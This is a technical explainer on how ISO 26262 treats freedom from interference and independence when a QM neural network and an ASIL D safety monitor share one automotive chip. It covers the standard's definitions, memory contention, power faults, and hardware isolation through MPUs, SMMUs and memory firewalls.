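# Freedom from interference between neural networks and safety monitors that share a chip

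## A neural network and its safety monitor on one chip

Carmakers are moving the software that brakes, steers, watches the road and manages the battery onto a few large chips. One program on such a chip may be a neural network, which learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. Another may be a monitor, simpler software that checks what the network proposes or what the car is doing and can override the network when it goes wrong. The two programs share memory and internal wiring, and often a power supply, so a fault in the network could disable the monitor just when the car needs it. Engineers call the absence of such knock-on failures freedom from interference.

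### ASIL and QM

The vocabulary comes from ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. For each hazard, developers first judge how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and whether the people involved could still control the outcome. Then they write a safety goal. The guidelines in Part 10 of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) use the airbag as an example. One hazard is that it deploys when it should not, and the goal is that it deploys only in a crash that requires it.

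The three judgements together determine the hazard's rating, called the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) defines an ASIL in Part 1, the vocabulary, as one of four levels that determine which requirements and safety measures developers must apply to avoid unreasonable risk. The levels run from A, the least stringent, to D, the most stringent. In *Apply ISO 26262 and ASIL levels*, the chip designer Arm gives a failed dashboard indicator as an example of a possible A and a brake malfunction as an example of a D. A hazard is labelled QM, for "quality managed", if ordinary quality processes are enough to address it.

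ISO notes that QM is not an ASIL. QM software may work very well, but an ASIL mainly concerns how people specified, built and checked a component, along with numerical targets for random hardware failures. A low error rate on test drives therefore does not by itself make QM software ASIL D.

### Why the network often stays at QM

Neural networks fit badly into this scheme. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, point out that engineers generally cannot determine whether a trained model meets its safety requirements by inspecting it or applying formal methods. Gaps in the training data can also produce unpredictable behaviour in rare conditions. The software around the model has problems too. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, it includes many third-party libraries and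 large frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, whose developers did not follow safety-related programming practices, and it usually runs on Linux. Designers of these frameworks and of the accelerators aim for good average speed, but the worst case can be much slower.

ISO has a companion document for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, but it does not solve the rating problem. CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, objects that it does not define how a machine-learning system should reach an ASIL. The 2025 paper *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* similarly finds that the document does not distinguish between methods for different integrity levels.

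A common solution is to leave the network at QM and assign the ASIL to the monitor, which is simple enough to develop rigorously. Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, apply this approach to a model that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery. A conventional monitor reads voltage and temperature and can block an estimate that might lead to thermal runaway. Skoglund and colleagues stress that the monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode of the complex component, or else that component keeps some of the safety requirements. Their monitor covers only some of the failure modes, so the battery model keeps some of those requirements.

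Other designs put safety requirements on the networks from the start. One safety concept in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* has redundant radar, lidar and camera channels, all built on neural networks, and an ASIL B voter that compares them. But if a developer leaves the network at QM, nearly the whole safety argument depends on the monitor, which has to run on time and with correct data whatever the network does.

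### Why makers put both on one chip

Separate chips would remove many of the ways the network could disturb the monitor. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (Abella, Cazorla and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a high-integrity microcontroller sits beside the powerful processor and brings the car to a safe state when something fails. This works if the microcontroller can manage every relevant error in time and the car has a safe state to go to.

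The reasons for sharing a chip are mostly commercial. Mauser, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles*, describe the move from cars with over 100 electronic control units to cars with a few central computers. Centralisation, with gateways that gather the signals from each zone of the car, reduces wiring and weight. Putting several functions on one system-on-chip (SoC), a chip that combines processors, accelerators and memory controllers, also cuts traffic on vehicle networks that are nearing their bandwidth limits. Nesti and colleagues add that a second computing platform may be too large, heavy and power-hungry for small vehicles and robots. However, *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) notes that the central computer becomes a single point of failure, which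 is one reason some researchers consider distributed designs more fault-tolerant.

A current example is the S32N7 series, which the chipmaker NXP (2026) unveiled in January for propulsion, vehicle dynamics, body, gateway and safety functions. NXP estimates that the series could cut total cost of ownership by up to 20% by eliminating dozens of hardware modules and simplifying wiring, electronics and software, but it gives no baseline for that figure. On its blog, NXP says one chip can do the work of up to eight control units. Bosch is the first customer to deploy the series, and in *NXP puts AI at the vehicle core*, Peddie (2026) expects production vehicles from 2027.

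NXP's product page, *S32N7 Super-Integration Processor for Software-Defined Vehicles*, still has a preproduction label. It lists up to eight Arm Cortex-A78AE cores, up to twelve Cortex-R52 cores, a neural processing unit, up to 36 MB of on-chip memory and up to two interfaces to external memory, but no GPU. The neural processing unit is for jobs such as predictive maintenance. NXP's Concer told All About Circuits that the chip is about "small engines that are doing a lot of different things in parallel", not about driving an autonomous car. A network that plans a path from camera images needs a chip with a larger accelerator, though the basic layout is similar.

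NXP also states that its development processes are certified for ASIL D and that the hardware provides freedom from interference. These are a useful starting point for a carmaker, but whether a particular network can disturb a particular monitor also depends on how the carmaker configures the chip and what software it loads.

### Inside the chip

**Processor cores** run ordinary programs, including the operating systems, the monitor and the code that feeds the network. Designers commonly run cores in lockstep for ASIL D work, and *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) describes dual-core lockstep as still the dominant mechanism. Two identical cores execute the same instructions while a comparator checks that they agree. One core runs slightly behind the other, so a disturbance that hits both at once affects them in different states. Abella and colleagues explain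 that any resulting errors will therefore differ, which lets the comparator detect them. The S32N7 has "split-lock" cores, which can work either as lockstep pairs or separately.

Lockstep protects against hardware faults in the cores. It does not help if another program has overwritten the monitor's data in shared memory, because both cores then read the same wrong value and their outputs still match. It also does not protect against delays, because both cores wait.

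**Accelerators** do most of the network's arithmetic. A GPU has many small arithmetic units that work in parallel, and a neural processing unit is more specialised for neural networks. A core starts the job, and the accelerator then fetches weights and images itself or uses a direct memory access (DMA) engine, which moves data without a core handling each transfer. Cores, GPUs and DMA engines are all initiators, meaning blocks that can issue memory accesses.

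**Memory** has several layers. Each core typically has small, fast private caches that hold copies of recently used data. Behind these, several cores share a larger last-level cache, which the accelerators also use on some chips. Data that does not fit in the caches stays in DRAM, the large and much slower main memory on separate chips. An interconnect carries requests between the initiators and memory, and a memory controller sets the order in which the DRAM serves them.

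All of this needs power, clock signals and reset lines, and heat spreads through the silicon from one block to the next. Designers can separate some of this hardware. *A Reliable, Time-Predictable Heterogeneous SoC for AI-Enhanced Mixed-Criticality Edge Applications* (Garofalo, Ottaviano et al., 2025) describes a research chip whose safety cores run in triple lockstep with private, error-corrected memory, but the whole chip still shares the interconnect and a larger on-chip memory.

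### A camera network and a braking monitor

A hypothetical car runs two programs on one SoC, with timings chosen for illustration. A QM camera network runs on the GPU and proposes a path every 50 ms. An ASIL D braking monitor runs on processor cores every 10 ms and can apply the brakes. When the monitor runs alone on the chip, each run takes 4 ms, with 1.6 ms spent computing and 2.4 ms spent waiting for memory.

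| Part of the chip | Camera network | Braking monitor | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Nearly all its arithmetic | No use | No |
| Processor cores and private caches | Linux, camera driver, starting GPU jobs | All its computing, on a lockstep pair | No, if each program has its own cores |
| Last-level cache | Images, weights, intermediate results | Its working data | Usually |
| Interconnect | Heavy traffic from GPU and DMA | Light traffic | Yes |
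| Memory controller and DRAM | Large, frequent transfers | Small transfers, but it must wait for them | Yes |
| Power, clocks, reset, heat | Large swings in demand | Small, steady demand | At least partly |

Traffic from the network mainly lengthens the time the monitor spends waiting, rather than computing. If the monitor has to finish before its next run begins, it has 10 ms, so the waiting can grow from 2.4 ms to 8.4 ms, a factor of 3.5, before the monitor is late. On their research chip, Garofalo and colleagues let a DMA engine copy data, with no limit on its traffic, out of the same external memory that a time-critical task was reading, and the task's latency rose 225-fold. That task did little except read memory, and the memory was of a small, slow type, so the figure does not carry over to a car's central computer. It does show that a margin of 3.5 cannot be relied on without measurement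 or enforced limits.

How late a response can be depends on the hazard. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) cites the ISO 26262 definition of the fault-tolerant time interval as the minimum time from when a fault occurs to when a hazardous event could occur. The car must detect the fault and reach a safe state in less than this time. According to the same paper, engineers can record definitively when a fault occurs, but they currently rely on subjective judgement to determine when the hazardous event begins.

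At 100 km/h a car covers a metre in 36 ms. Suppose a fault makes the network propose a dangerous path just after the monitor has read its inputs. The monitor's next run starts almost 10 ms later and takes 4 ms, so the car travels 39 cm in the roughly 14 ms before the brake command. If the monitor loses one run to interference, the delay grows to 24 ms and the distance to 67 cm. The brakes then need additional time to act. The delay from a single lost run may well fit within the allowed interval, but a monitor that has stopped altogether will never detect the fault.

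The network could disturb the monitor by several routes:

- The network's software, the GPU or a DMA engine could write into the monitor's memory, and *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs* (2026) warns that DMA engines can bypass access checks on the initiator's side.
- The network's software could take processor time or a device that the monitor needs, or crash an operating system on which both depend.
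- The network's traffic could crowd the last-level cache, the interconnect and main memory, the three sources of contention that researchers have studied most according to *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (2025), and so make the monitor late.
- If the monitor also used the GPU or neural unit, a long or stuck network job could keep it waiting.
- A burst of GPU work could pull down a shared supply voltage, or heat the chip until it slows its clocks or resets.
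- The network could send the monitor a path that is corrupted, out of date or out of order, or send nothing at all.

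## What ISO 26262 means by interference and independence

Some of these routes lead from the network to the monitor. Others start in something both programs depend on, such as the power supply, and affect both at once. ISO 26262 has different terms for the two patterns. A developer may have to rule out only failures that spread from one program to the other, or also failures with a shared cause, depending on how the safety argument uses the network.

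### The four definitions

Part 1 of the 2018 edition defines these terms for elements. An element is a system or any part of one, in hardware or software, so the camera network, the braking monitor, the GPU and the voltage regulator are all elements. An item is the system or function that a developer applies the standard to, such as automatic emergency braking.

- A cascading failure (definition 3.17) is a failure of one element, with a root cause inside or outside that element, which then makes another element fail.
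- A common cause failure (3.18) is a failure of two or more elements that comes directly from one event or root cause. The cause may be internal or external to all of them.
- Freedom from interference (3.65) is the absence, between two or more elements, of cascading failures that could violate a safety requirement.
- Independence (3.78) is the absence, between two or more elements, of any dependent failures that could violate a safety requirement. Dependent failures include both cascading and common cause failures.

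The standard also uses "independence" for the separation between people who build something and people who assess it, which is a different matter.

Many explanations still follow the first edition, from 2011. For example, the certification company exida gives a careful account that uses the old numbers (1.13, 1.14, 1.49 and 1.61 for the four terms above). Two changes since then affect a shared chip. In 2011 a cascading failure had to stay within one item, but the definition now includes failures that spread to a different item. The entertainment system and the brakes may well be different items on a central computer. The 2011 edition also had a note that cascading failures are not common cause failures. Under the new note, a cascading failure can be the root cause of a common cause failure, so one chain of events may contain both.

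Freedom from interference is directional. TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* reproduces an example from Part 1 in which one element is free from interference by a second if nothing that goes wrong in the second can make the first fail. The monitor can therefore be free from interference by the network even though the monitor's function includes switching the network off.

Two elements can be free from interference and still not be independent. Suppose hardware blocks every stray write by the camera network and caps its memory traffic, so that no fault in the network can reach the monitor, but both programs calculate distance from the same faulty camera calibration file. The network then places a stopped lorry 20 metres too far away, and the monitor calculates the same wrong distance. Neither program has interfered with the other, but a single error has made both fail. Independent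 elements, however, are always free from interference, because independence rules out harmful cascading failures between them.

### Coexistence

Part 9 of the standard allows two ways to put a QM network next to an ASIL D monitor. The first is coexistence, for which Clause 6 sets the criteria. The network then has no safety requirements, so the monitor alone must keep the car safe whatever path the network proposes.

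According to AUTOSAR (2024), a partnership that standardises vehicle software, clause 7.4.8 of Part 6 applies when software components have different ASILs. By default, the developer must build all of the software to the highest one. The alternative is to ensure that the lower-rated components cannot interfere with the higher-rated ones. For the camera network, the default would mean developing Linux, the GPU driver and the machine-learning framework to ASIL D.

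According to TASKING, a component may keep its lower rating only if the developer can show, for each safety requirement of the element that contains it, that it cannot interfere with any higher-rated component. Otherwise, it takes the highest ASIL among the components that the developer could not show to be protected from it. Suppose the chip also runs an ASIL B lane-keeping program. If the developer can prove that the network cannot disturb the ASIL D monitor but cannot prove the same for lane keeping, the network must meet ASIL B.

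Clause 6 also uses "interference" in a narrower sense, covering only cascading failures from a component with no ASIL or a lower ASIL to one with a higher ASIL. exida warns that this is easy to confuse with the Part 1 definition, in which ratings play no role. If one ASIL D program crashes another, the crash is not interference under clause 6, but the two programs are not free from interference under Part 1. A developer who checks only clause 6 will therefore protect the monitor from the network but may leave it exposed to, for example, an ASIL D steering program in the same partition. Only the careful development of the steering program would then protect the monitor from it.

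A partition is a set of software with its own enforced share of memory, processor time and devices. If the developer relies on partitions, Part 6 adds conditions:

- The partitions must use shared resources in a way that preserves freedom from interference.
- At ASIL D, dedicated hardware features or something equivalent must support the partitioning.
- The software that enforces the partitions must meet at least the highest ASIL found inside any of them.
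- The developer must verify the partitioning during integration and testing.

Partitioning is hard to test. TASKING points out that partitioning requirements are often negative, for example that one partition must never be able to modify another's memory. The mechanism is also configurable, so it is hard to know when the tests are sufficient.

### Decomposition

Under clause 5 of Part 9, the developer splits one safety requirement into redundant requirements and assigns them to different elements. Each redundant requirement must satisfy the original by itself, and the developer may then apply a lower ASIL to some of them. ISO's definition of this process, called ASIL decomposition, includes "sufficient independence" between the elements, so freedom from interference alone is not enough.

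The notation puts each part's rating first and the original rating in brackets. An ASIL D requirement can become B(D) plus B(D), C(D) plus A(D), or D(D) plus QM(D). For the hypothetical car, the original requirement might be that the car never follows a path into an obstacle. The requirement that the network must not propose such a path is then rated QM(D), and the requirement that the monitor must block such a path is rated ASIL D(D).

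The monitor stays at ASIL D, so this split does not make it any cheaper. The split lets the network's developers use ordinary quality processes even though the network now has a safety requirement. This is useful when the requirement initially applies to the whole driving function and the developer needs a formal way to move the rating to the monitor. ISO notes that decomposition does not apply to the requirements for random hardware failures, and that confirmation measures, such as audits and assessments, stay at the level of the original safety goal.

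Decomposition also does not help where a monitor has gaps. The battery monitor of Skoglund and colleagues does not cover some failure modes, and for those no second element meets the requirement by itself. The requirement therefore cannot be decomposed, and the network keeps it at its full rating.

### Whether a monitor needs independence under coexistence

Decomposition requires independence by definition. It is less clear whether coexistence does, because clause 6 concerns only cascading failures. A developer who read only that clause could leave the shared power supply out of the argument.

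Other parts of the standard make that hard to defend. Clause 7 of Part 9, on the analysis of dependent failures, includes functions and their safety mechanisms among the arrangements the analyst should examine. A safety mechanism, such as the monitor, is a technical measure that detects or controls faults. However, the purpose of the analysis, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, is to find single causes that could defeat a "required" independence or freedom from interference, so the requirement itself has to come from somewhere else.

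A monitor needs independence because of how the standard counts faults. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* describes a dual-point failure as one caused by two independent faults that together violate a safety goal. The basic example is a fault in a safety-related element combined with a fault in the safety mechanism that should have caught it. The monitor makes the car safer because these two faults rarely occur together, which is true only if they do not have a common cause.

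An example with invented numbers shows how much independence matters. Suppose the network proposes a dangerous path once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor is out of action for one millionth of the time. If these failures are independent, they coincide once in a billion hours. If a shared event also corrupts the path and stops the monitor together once in ten million hours, the total rate is about a hundred times higher, and almost all of it comes from the shared event.

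The dual-point example seems to apply under coexistence too. The monitor is there because the network can create a hazard, and an event that creates the hazard while disabling the monitor violates the safety goal however the network is classified. A strict reader could object that the network has no safety requirement under coexistence and so is not a safety-related element, but this seems too formal.

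The most reasonable reading is therefore that the monitor needs independence under both routes, but only from dependent failures that could violate a safety requirement. If a power cut stops both programs and the car still stops safely by other means, the two have failed together without losing their independence. A voltage dip that hangs the monitor and leaves the network running with corrupted weights could violate a safety requirement, so the developer has to deal with it even if clause 6 does not mention it.

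### The fault groups in Annex D

Annex D of Part 6 gives three groups of example faults through which one piece of software can interfere with another. AUTOSAR splits the second group into timing faults and execution faults because different mechanisms handle them.

**Memory.** This group includes corrupted content, inconsistent data, reading or writing memory that belongs to another program, and stack overflow or underflow, where a program runs past either end of its working area. Data can become inconsistent if, for example, the network replaces its proposed path while the monitor is reading it. The monitor may then get the first half of the old path and the second half of the new one, and check a path that the network never proposed.

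**Timing and execution.** A program may be blocked from running or receive the wrong amount of processor time. Programs may synchronise incorrectly, wait for each other forever (deadlock), or keep reacting to each other without making progress (livelock).

**Exchange of information.** Messages may be lost, repeated, delayed, inserted, corrupted or out of order, or a program may block the channel.

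The annex is a good starting point for software on processor cores, but it fits a chip with a large accelerator less well. It concerns software elements, so it has no group for a voltage dip, a stopped clock, an overheated chip or a GPU busy with a long job. Contention for caches and memory is also easy to miss. A network that runs on its own cores and stays within its scheduled processor time can still delay the monitor through memory traffic. The annex deals with interference, not common causes, so the wrong calibration file would not appear in any of the three groups.

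### The definitions applied to five cases

The table applies the definitions to the camera network and the braking monitor. In the first four cases, we assume that losing the monitor would violate a safety requirement.

| Case | Cascading failure from network to monitor? | Common cause failure? | Freedom from interference | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network overwrites the monitor's data | Yes | No | Lost | Lost |
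| The network's load makes the monitor miss its deadline | Yes, if the overload counts as a failure of the network | No | Lost, on that reading | Lost, on that reading |
| The shared supply fails by itself | No | Yes | Kept | Lost |
| The network's current surge drags the supply down | Yes, through the supply | Yes, if the network fails too | Lost | Lost |
| The network silences the monitor, and the silence triggers a safe stop | Yes | No | Kept, if the stop satisfies the safety requirement | Kept, on the same condition |

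#### Overload

A monitor can slow down without failing. In the example car, traffic from the neural network could double the monitor's wait for memory, and the monitor would still finish well within its 10 ms period. It misses the deadline only when the wait exceeds 8.4 ms.

Even then, it is debatable whether the network has caused a cascading failure. A cascading failure starts with an element that fails, but an element can make another one fail while working correctly itself, a problem Haworth (2017) raised in *A question about ISO26262* on a system-safety mailing list. For example, the camera network may deliver a correct path every 50 ms and still flood the memory controller.

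Martyn Thomas agreed that an element can meet its specification while taking too many processor cycles or holding a shared resource. Another participant said that an element which "spams" another has failed, and Thomas did not dispute this. He said engineers usually cannot assess everything that every element might do, so they need protection in the architecture, such as separate processors or a high-integrity scheduler. In the same discussion, Ward (2017, *A question about ISO26262*) expected the second edition to cover normally operating elements through guidance on dependent failure initiators, the root causes that can make several elements fail.

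The second edition added ISO's framework for identifying dependent failures, as Annex C of Part 9. But the definition of a cascading failure still begins with a failed element, and the 2018 vocabulary describes a failure as the end of an intended behaviour because of a fault. Someone could cite that wording to exclude memory contention from the analysis. That would be a poor decision, since the monitor is just as late whether or not a fault caused the delay.

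A developer can remove the ambiguity by setting a limit on the network's memory traffic, so that exceeding it counts as a failure. Hardware or software with the monitor's rating has to enforce the limit, because using the network's own software would give the QM network a safety requirement, which coexistence does not allow.

#### Supply faults

A supply fault can count as a cascading failure or a common cause failure, depending partly on which elements the analyst is comparing. If the voltage regulator breaks, the failure cascades from the regulator to the monitor. Between the network and the monitor, however, it is a common cause failure, because both lose power from the same event and neither has affected the other.

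The current surge is harder to classify. The network draws a burst of current, the supply voltage falls, and the monitor fails. This is a cascading failure from the network to the monitor through the power supply. If the low voltage also makes the network fail, the failure of both programs is a common cause failure that began with the network. Under the 2011 notes, an analyst would have had to choose one category, but the 2018 note allows both.

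The surge starts in the network, so a team must rule it out or control it even on the narrowest reading of clause 6, which sets the criteria for coexistence. A team that treats all power problems as common causes might miss this and conclude that clause 6 does not apply. The surge may also be normal behaviour for a busy GPU, in which case Haworth's question comes up again.

#### A silenced monitor

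Suppose a fault in the network causes the monitor to fail and stop running. A separate watchdog, a device that checks for a regular signal from the monitor, detects that the signal is missing and stops the car.

exida concludes that elements can have cascading failures between them and still be free from interference, as long as none of those failures violates a safety goal. The formal definition, however, refers to safety requirements, which are more detailed than goals. If the requirement is that the car must reach a safe state in time, the stop satisfies it. If the requirement is that the monitor must check every path within 10 ms, the silence violates it, even though nobody is in danger. The developer therefore has to write the requirement so that a timely stop is an acceptable response to silence.

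The argument also requires that the watchdog still works after the fault that stopped the monitor, that the car stops within the fault-tolerant time interval, and that the monitor stops sending its regular signal. If the network has overwritten the monitor's obstacle list with zeros, the monitor may keep sending that signal and approve every path.

Stopping must also be safe. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may create a new hazard, and with this design a QM network can trigger such a stop at any time. For automated driving, UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* argues that the vehicle must have enough redundancy to keep operating fully after it detects a fault, typically through independent hardware. In such a car, silencing the monitor would probably violate a safety requirement, so the network could not be allowed to do it.

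### Rushby's stricter test

Aircraft engineers faced a similar problem when they began to put several functions on one computer. In *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999), a report for NASA, John Rushby proposed judging a partitioned system by whether it confines faults as effectively as an ideal system in which each partition has its own processor and devices, and partitions communicate only over dedicated lines.

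Rushby divided this into spatial and temporal requirements. The spatial requirement is that software in one partition must not be able to change another partition's code or private data, or command its private devices. The temporal requirement is that it must not affect the service another partition gets from shared resources, including how quickly and regularly that service arrives.

ISO 26262 is less strict than Rushby's criterion. In the example car, the monitor takes 4 ms when it runs alone. A strict reading of Rushby's criterion would keep it at 4 ms whatever the network did. Under ISO 26262, the network may slow it to almost 10 ms, provided that the monitor still meets its safety requirements and the developer can show that it will never take longer. The difference is even clearer when the network silences the monitor. A safe stop afterwards would not satisfy Rushby's criterion, because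 the network could not have silenced the monitor if they had run on separate processors.

The weaker test allows fuller use of shared hardware, which strict separation in time can leave idle. But it is a poor fit for neural networks in particular, because developers retrain and replace them often. A new version with larger layers may produce more memory traffic, which would invalidate the old measurements of the monitor's delay. With Rushby's kind of separation, the monitor's timing evidence would remain valid. An enforced cap on the network's traffic is a compromise. The monitor may run more slowly than it would alone, but its worst-case delay depends on the cap and not on the version of the network.

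Independence in ISO 26262 covers failures of shared power supplies and clocks, which partitioning software cannot protect against. Separate processors could each have their own supply and clock, but when two programs share a chip, a loss of power stops every partition.

### The third edition

The 2018 edition remains in force as of December 2026, and its replacement is still in preparation. ISO lists the current Part 9 as a standard to be revised. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened 12-week ballots on the drafts of Part 5, which covers hardware development, and Part 8, which covers supporting processes. Voting runs until early January 2027.

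Part 1, which contains the definitions, and Part 9, which contains the rules for coexistence and decomposition, appear to be moving more slowly. In July 2026, ISO still listed both as second working drafts, an earlier stage than a ballot draft. The comment period for Part 9 had closed on 3 March.

In January 2024, UL forecast that the next edition of ISO 26262 would be published in 2027, with AI among its new topics. That date is still possible but leaves limited time to resolve comments on the drafts. Until then, developers have to work with the 2018 edition, whose definition of cascading failure does not clearly cover a network that slows the monitor while the network itself is working as intended.

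## Keeping the network out of the monitor's memory

The most direct way for the camera network to disable the braking monitor is to overwrite its data. Hardware can prevent this by checking the address of every read or write against a set of rules. It can do this at the core that runs the program, where requests leave a device such as a GPU, or just in front of the memory. A shared chip usually needs checks in more than one of these places, because a check at the core covers only what that core writes.

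### Checks at the core

Small real-time cores usually have a memory protection unit (MPU). It holds a short list of address ranges and whether the running program may read, write or execute each one. If no range permits an access, the core abandons the instruction and jumps to an error handler. The operating system loads a different list each time it switches programs.

Cores that run Linux have a memory management unit (MMU) instead. Programs on these cores use virtual addresses, and the MMU looks up each one in a table to find the physical address. The table maps memory in blocks called pages, typically 4 KB each. A program cannot write to a page that its table leaves out or marks as read-only.

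According to *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, ASIL C and D typically require an MPU. The guideline also gives weaker methods that can be enough for ASIL A or B. For example, the monitor can store each variable twice, once normally and once with every bit inverted, and compare the two when it reads them. If random data overwrites a 32-bit variable and its copy, the chance that they still match is about one in four billion. This method detects the damage but doesn't recover the lost data, so the car needs a safe way to carry on without it.

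### How a DMA engine gets around the core

Suppose that in the hypothetical car the camera driver has 8 MB of image buffers, and that the monitor's obstacle list comes directly after them in memory. A DMA engine copies each 6 MB image into the buffers. Because of a bug, the driver starts one copy halfway through the buffers, where only 4 MB remain. If the chip checks accesses only at the core, the following happens:

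1. The driver writes the start address and length into the DMA engine's control registers. The core's MMU allows this, because the driver needs those registers for every image.
2. The DMA engine copies the image. Its writes go directly to the interconnect, so the core's MMU does not check them.
3. The first 4 MB fill the rest of the buffers. The other 2 MB overwrite the obstacle list and whatever comes after it.
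4. On its next run, the monitor reads pixel values as distances to obstacles. Lockstep does not detect this, and neither does error-correcting memory, which has stored the pixels correctly.

A GPU can do the same damage if its driver gives it a wrong buffer address.

Now suppose the chip also checks where the DMA engine writes. The copy starts as before, but after 4 MB the next address is outside the area that the network's DMA channel may use. The hardware blocks the write and reports an error. The network gets an incomplete image and may propose a bad path or crash. The monitor still has its obstacle list, so it can reject a bad path.

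The DMA engine's registers need protection too. If the monitor has a DMA channel with access to its memory, and the camera driver can program that channel, the driver can use the monitor's permissions to overwrite the obstacle list.

### Translation for devices

A system memory management unit (SMMU) translates addresses and checks memory accesses for devices, as the MMU does for a core. Arm's *Learn the Architecture* (2023) explains that each request from a device carries a StreamID, a number the SMMU uses to find an entry in a table. That entry points to the device's translation tables. Translation can have two stages, one that the operating system sets up and one for a hypervisor, the software that divides a machine among several operating systems. If both stages permit the access, the SMMU forwards it with the physical address.

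A DMA engine with several channels can have a different StreamID for each, so the network's channel and the monitor's channel can have different tables.

If a translation fails, the SMMU can end the access, either with an error or by silently discarding the write. It can also hold the access and interrupt a core so that software can decide whether to retry. While the GPU waits for this decision, its memory appears very slow. The delay is tolerable for the network but would matter if the monitor used the same GPU.

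While an SMMU is switched off, it passes addresses through unchanged and protects nothing, unless software has set it to reject everything. Software can also exempt a single stream from translation. A developer therefore has to show what the network's devices can do from the moment the chip starts, including before the tables are filled in.

Some accelerators that connect over PCI Express can also store translations themselves and send addresses that are already translated. Depending on a setting, the SMMU may let these through without checking them again. SMMUs in practice also cover only some of the initiators on a chip, according to *System-Level Isolation for Mixed-Criticality RISC-V SoCs*, a 2026 paper by Luís Cunha and colleagues at the University of Minho and Infineon.

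### Firewalls at the memory

A firewall in front of the memory can check every access, whichever block sent it, but each access needs a label that identifies its source.

NXP's *S32N55* (2025), an application note for a real-time chip in the S32N family, describes one such system. Hardware next to each initiator attaches an identifier to each access. The identifier contains one number for the "cohort", a group of cores and other resources that work together, and another for a domain within it. A checker in front of the memory compares the identifier, the address and the type of access with its rules. For DMA engines, the channel number can select the identifier.

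In NXP's worked example, one DMA channel may write to 8 KB of on-chip memory. A transfer that ends 4 KB into this area succeeds. If the transfer starts at the same address but continues to 12 KB, the checker denies the write. If the alarm is on, the checker also records the address and the identifier.

The network must still pass its proposed path to the monitor. Firewalls of this kind have separate read and write permissions, so the developer can set aside a small buffer that the network can write to and the monitor can only read. The network doesn't need access to the rest of the monitor's memory.

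A firewall can only tell accesses apart by their labels. The S32N55's Cortex-R52 cores can run several virtual machines, and each access has a field for the virtual machine's number, but the core sets that field to zero on ordinary memory accesses. The firewall therefore cannot use the number to separate two virtual machines on the same core, and the core's own protection unit has to do it. It is safer to run the network's software and the monitor on different cores.

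### How chips differ

Cunha and colleagues compared the isolation hardware of six chipmakers and found little consistency. Some chips distinguish only two domains, usually "secure" and "non-secure". Others have 8, 16 or 32, and Infineon's TC4 has up to 80. With two domains, a developer can separate one network from one monitor but has no domain left for, say, a lane-keeping program with its own rating. Some Renesas chips assign the same permissions to a group of initiators, so a low-rated initiator may get access that only another member of its group needs.

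They also point out a gap in NXP's S32G, a chip for vehicle gateways and central computers. Its Cortex-A53 cores share one identifier within each cluster. If the network's software and the monitor ran on different cores in the same cluster, the firewall would treat their accesses alike. Only the cores' MMUs would keep the two apart. A monitor on one of the S32G's separate Cortex-M7 cores would not have this problem.

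RISC-V, an open processor architecture, has no settled method yet. The paper compares three proposals:

| Proposal | What it can separate | Number of domains | Delay that its checker added |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-V Worlds | Individual applications | 32, with 128 proposed | 2 clock cycles |
| SmMTT | Operating systems, but not the applications within one | 64 | Not measured |
| IOPMP | Hardware initiators; the chip designer decides how to label them | Not defined for software | 3 cycles at best, 10 in the slowest case tested |

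To measure the delays, Cunha and colleagues built the checkers into a small RISC-V system and had a DMA engine request one word at a time. The Worlds checker compares all its rules at once, so it always takes the same time. Their version of IOPMP groups its rules and checks one group per cycle, so a match in the eighth group takes seven cycles longer than a match in the first. They left out SmMTT's checker because it looks up permissions in memory, which makes its delay hard to predict.

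These delays are unlikely to rule out a checker for the braking monitor. If each of the monitor's memory accesses takes 100 ns and the checker runs at 1 GHz, two extra cycles per access would lengthen the monitor's 2.4 ms of waiting by 2%, or about 0.05 ms. Ten cycles would add only 0.24 ms, and the monitor has 6 ms to spare. Software that constantly reads and writes device registers would slow down more, because caches do not help with those accesses.

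How much chip area the checkers take up is less certain. In a system with one core and few peripherals, a standard Worlds checker with 16 rules took up about 15% of the hardware with 32 identifiers and 18% with 128. Cunha and colleagues propose listing only the identifiers with access to each region, instead of storing permissions for all of them. This kept the share at about 14% regardless of the number of identifiers, but it lets fewer programs share a region. They estimate that it would reduce the hardware in a larger chip by up to 5%. That estimate assumes the checkers grow in proportion to the chip, which seems pessimistic for a chip with a big GPU. It is also based on programmable logic, and the figure for a manufactured chip could differ.

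### Who may change the rules

A firewall does not protect the monitor if the network's software can reprogram the firewall. Arm's TrustZone divides a chip into a secure and a non-secure side. Cunha and colleagues note that the operating system on the secure side keeps full control over the memory firewalls and can reprogram them while the car is running. A fault in that operating system could therefore leave the monitor's memory unprotected.

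Texas Instruments (2022) describes how, on some of its automotive chips, one controller has exclusive control of the firewalls over a dedicated connection, and other software has to send it requests. Texas Instruments' *Firewall FAQ* explains that software can claim a firewall region, after which the firmware rejects changes from anyone else. However, most regions start without an owner, and any software that can send requests can program a region that has no owner. The firmware also does not check whether the requested permissions are sensible. If the monitor's developer forgets to claim a region, a mistaken request from the network's side could open it.

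On the S32N55, only a chip-wide partition manager can set the outer limits of each cohort's memory, and a manager inside each cohort divides that memory among its domains. The hardware identifies the cohort's manager by its domain number, which is always 1. NXP's examples include a fallback rule that assigns domain 1 to any access that matches no other rule. This avoids errors during setup, but in a finished car it could give an unrecognised program the right to change its cohort's rules. The network and the monitor should therefore be in different cohorts, because the partition manager's limits still hold even if a cohort's own rules are changed.

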